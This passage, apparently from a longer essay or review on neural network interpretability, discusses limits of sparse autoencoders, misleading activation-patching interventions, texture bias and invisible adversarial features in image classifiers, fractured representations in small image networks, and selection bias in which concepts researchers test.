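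The study's other experiment is harder to dismiss because the true features were known. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 artificial features into 100 activations, with about 20 features present at a time and some far more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, though they reconstructed about 71 percent of the variance. The fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the rare features. Real networks may have fewer features per activation than this. In an easier test with 512 features in 256 activations, Heap and colleagues recovered nearly all the features when they set the penalty well.

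### Features that change from run to run

If an autoencoder found the network's own concepts, training it again should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same text, varying only their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30 percent of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, and 42 percent for the much smaller Pythia 160M. When they compared nine autoencoders, about 35 percent of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight.

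Many of the unshared features had good descriptions. One was active on "the" and similar words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1, yet the second autoencoder had no close match. A clear label therefore does not guarantee that the feature would appear in another run, and a concept's absence from one run does not show that the network lacks it.

The overlap depends a lot on the method. It was larger for the autoencoders described earlier, which are trained with a penalty on their coefficients, than for a newer design that keeps only a fixed number of the largest coefficients. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used the older design and fewer features, found that more than 90 percent of features were shared. The overlap also grew with longer training and shrank as features were added.

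The size of a sparse autoencoder also affects what counts as one concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that encodes three colors and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe it, but a larger autoencoder may learn nine, one for each combination. Suppose that "blue" and "square" each have strength 1 and their directions are at right angles. If all feature directions have length 1, two separate features need coefficients of 1 and 1, which gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature needs a coefficient of √2, which gives a penalty of only about 1.41λ. Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the combined feature has the lower training loss, even though the network encodes color and shape separately.

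Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training another autoencoder on the 49,152 directions that the first had learned. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts such as scientists, famous people, German and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time. But the parts accounted for 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the larger features were more than combinations of these parts. The researchers also found that larger autoencoders contain entirely new features, such as one for the phrase "make sure".

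They conclude that no single autoencoder size gives a complete list of indivisible concepts. This result is about autoencoders and doesn't show whether GPT-2 computes with "Einstein" as a unit. To find out, researchers would have to change the whole "Einstein" direction and its parts separately and see which changes affect later layers.

### When an intervention creates the effect

Researchers can test a label by changing activations and checking whether the output changes as the label predicts. A label can pass this test and still misdescribe what the network normally computes, because the change can produce the predicted output by a route that the network never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen when researchers copy activations from another input along only one direction of a layer.

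Suppose that a layer has two activations, *x* and *y*, and that the output equals *y*. The value of *x* differs between two inputs, but no later layer uses it. The value of *y* is zero for both inputs. A researcher now copies from the first input to the second, either the whole layer or only the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2:

| | *x* | *y* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second input | −1 | 0 | 0 |
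| Second input, whole layer copied | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second input, diagonal copied | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Copying the whole layer changes nothing, since the output doesn't depend on *x*. Copying the diagonal transfers the difference in *x* to *y* and changes the output. A researcher who saw only the last row would conclude that the network uses the diagonal to distinguish the inputs.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model that had to choose the right one of two names to complete a sentence. It was in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that copying this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, while copying the whole layer slightly increased it. The same effect may explain why researchers can change a fact in a language model by editing a layer that doesn't seem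 to store it, as Hase and colleagues had shown.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. The example is compatible with this view because the layer has a second direction besides the diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, and the output depends on the difference between the two. Both directions distinguish the inputs, but their effects normally cancel. On this description, the network encodes the distinction twice, and the intervention stops one copy from canceling the other. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. They find cancellation implausible because their argument predicts a direction like this in every layer of a certain kind between two parts of the network that exchange the information, and it would be odd for a network to maintain canceling copies in all of those layers.

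A larger effect from one direction than from the whole layer is a warning sign, but it isn't decisive. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a direction Makelov and colleagues confirmed by other means also had a larger effect than copying everything. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most. The edits to Othello-GPT carry less of this risk because they used probes trained only to read the board. In the example above, a probe with a penalty on its weights would use *x* alone, and changing *x* has no effect.

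Interventions can also fail to reveal a variable that the network uses. McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023 that when they disabled one part of a language model, later parts that are normally inactive sometimes took over. Disabling a part may then have little effect even though the model normally uses it.

### Textures and invisible patterns

A confounder can mislead researchers even when the probe, the examples and the intervention are all sound. In ordinary photographs, a cat's outline and its fur occur together, so researchers may label a variable "cat" when it detects only one of them. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues separated the two with pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People classified these pictures by shape about 96 percent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ordinary photographs, did so only 22 percent of the time and otherwise classified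 them by texture.

The same kind of network followed shape 81 percent of the time when it was trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless. The bias toward texture therefore came largely from training on photographs in which texture was a useful cue. Larger models have since moved much closer to people. Dehghani and colleagues reported in 2023 that a vision transformer with 22 billion weights followed shape 87 percent of the time. The claim that networks rely on texture where people rely on shape was fair for the classifiers of 2019 but no longer describes large vision models. The experiment shows how to expose a confounder, and Chess960 serves a similar purpose for chess concepts.

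Besides shape and texture, which are both human concepts, classifiers use patterns that people cannot see, as Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019. They altered each training picture so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but a classifier assigned it to another category. They then labeled the picture with that category, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these pictures still got about 63 percent of ordinary test pictures right, with ten categories to choose from. The invisible changes must have contained patterns that also help identify cats in ordinary pictures.

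For such a network, the label "cat" omits part of what the variable responds to, and no human word would describe that part. But in a response published the same year, Nakkiran constructed invisible changes that fooled a classifier but from which a new classifier learned nothing useful. Some of these errors are therefore just flaws in a particular network.

Scale has helped less here than with texture. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues trained image classifiers to resist invisible changes, but their best one got only 74 percent of altered pictures right in a similar test with ten categories, where good classifiers get nearly all the unaltered pictures right. The researchers predicted that larger models would level off at about 90 percent. From a small test, they estimated that people would also level off at about 90 percent, because some of the changes had made the pictures ambiguous. Part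 of the classifier's shortfall is therefore due to a fault in the test rather than a difference between networks and people.

### The same picture from different parts

Two networks can give identical outputs even if only one of them has parts that match human concepts. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares small networks that each draw one picture by computing each pixel's color from its position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained others in the standard way to reproduce the finished pictures.

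In the network bred to draw a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye while the rest of the face stayed intact. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that did not correspond to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network computes in several places what it could compute once, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another.

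Two networks can draw the same symmetrical butterfly in different ways. One computes each pixel's distance from the center line and uses the same rule for both sides. The other learns separate rules for the left and right wings that happen to agree. Changing one weight in the first network alters both wings alike, while in the second it may alter only one. "The network knows that butterflies are symmetrical" therefore describes the first network well but the second poorly. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that representations can be equivalent in everything we observe and still differ under intervention.

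Kumar and colleagues propose that standard training tends to produce fractured representations, and they question the belief that scale improves them. Their experiment is narrow evidence for this, because a network that draws only one skull gains nothing from controlling the mouth separately, while one that draws thousands of different faces probably does. The church generator, for example, could lose many of its trees without any change to the buildings. The bred networks also had an advantage, since visitors kept choosing pictures that produced interesting variations. But larger networks don't always represent things separately either. Deleting one pawn from the encoded board of Karvonen's chess model made the other pawns harder to read.

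### Which concepts researchers look for

Researchers can test only the concepts they can specify, and they are more likely to publish the ones that match. Suppose a network depends on 1,000 variables, of which 50 match named concepts. Researchers who test 60 named concepts and find those 50 can truthfully report a success rate of 83 percent, although 95 percent of the variables match nothing on their list. The success rate measures the share of tested concepts found in the network, so a high rate doesn't mean that most of the network is human-like.

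Results are more informative when researchers also report the concepts they failed to find, as the AlphaZero and Network Dissection studies did. But to measure how much of a network is human-like, researchers have to start from the network and ask how much of it people can describe. Sparse autoencoders come closest to this. Korznikov and colleagues tested fully trained ones on the language model Gemma 2 2B, and these left about 15 percent of the variance unexplained. Adding features helps, but with diminishing returns. In Leask and colleagues' autoencoders for GPT-2, going from 768 to 98,304 features reduced the error by 58 percent, and the last doubling reduced it by only 6 percent.

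The part of a network's activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct can matter more than its size suggests. OpenAI reported in 2024 that when it replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

People can rebuild an activation from features without understanding it, because they still have to describe the features. Paulo and Belrose tested descriptions on equal numbers of texts where a feature was active and inactive, so guessing would score about 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62. The word-based directions in Anthropic's Claude models have clear labels by design, but they account for at most 10 percent of the variance.

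These figures measure different things in different networks, so they can't be combined into a single share. Explaining whole answers is even harder. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how a Claude model computed its answers and found the results satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they wrote, they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.
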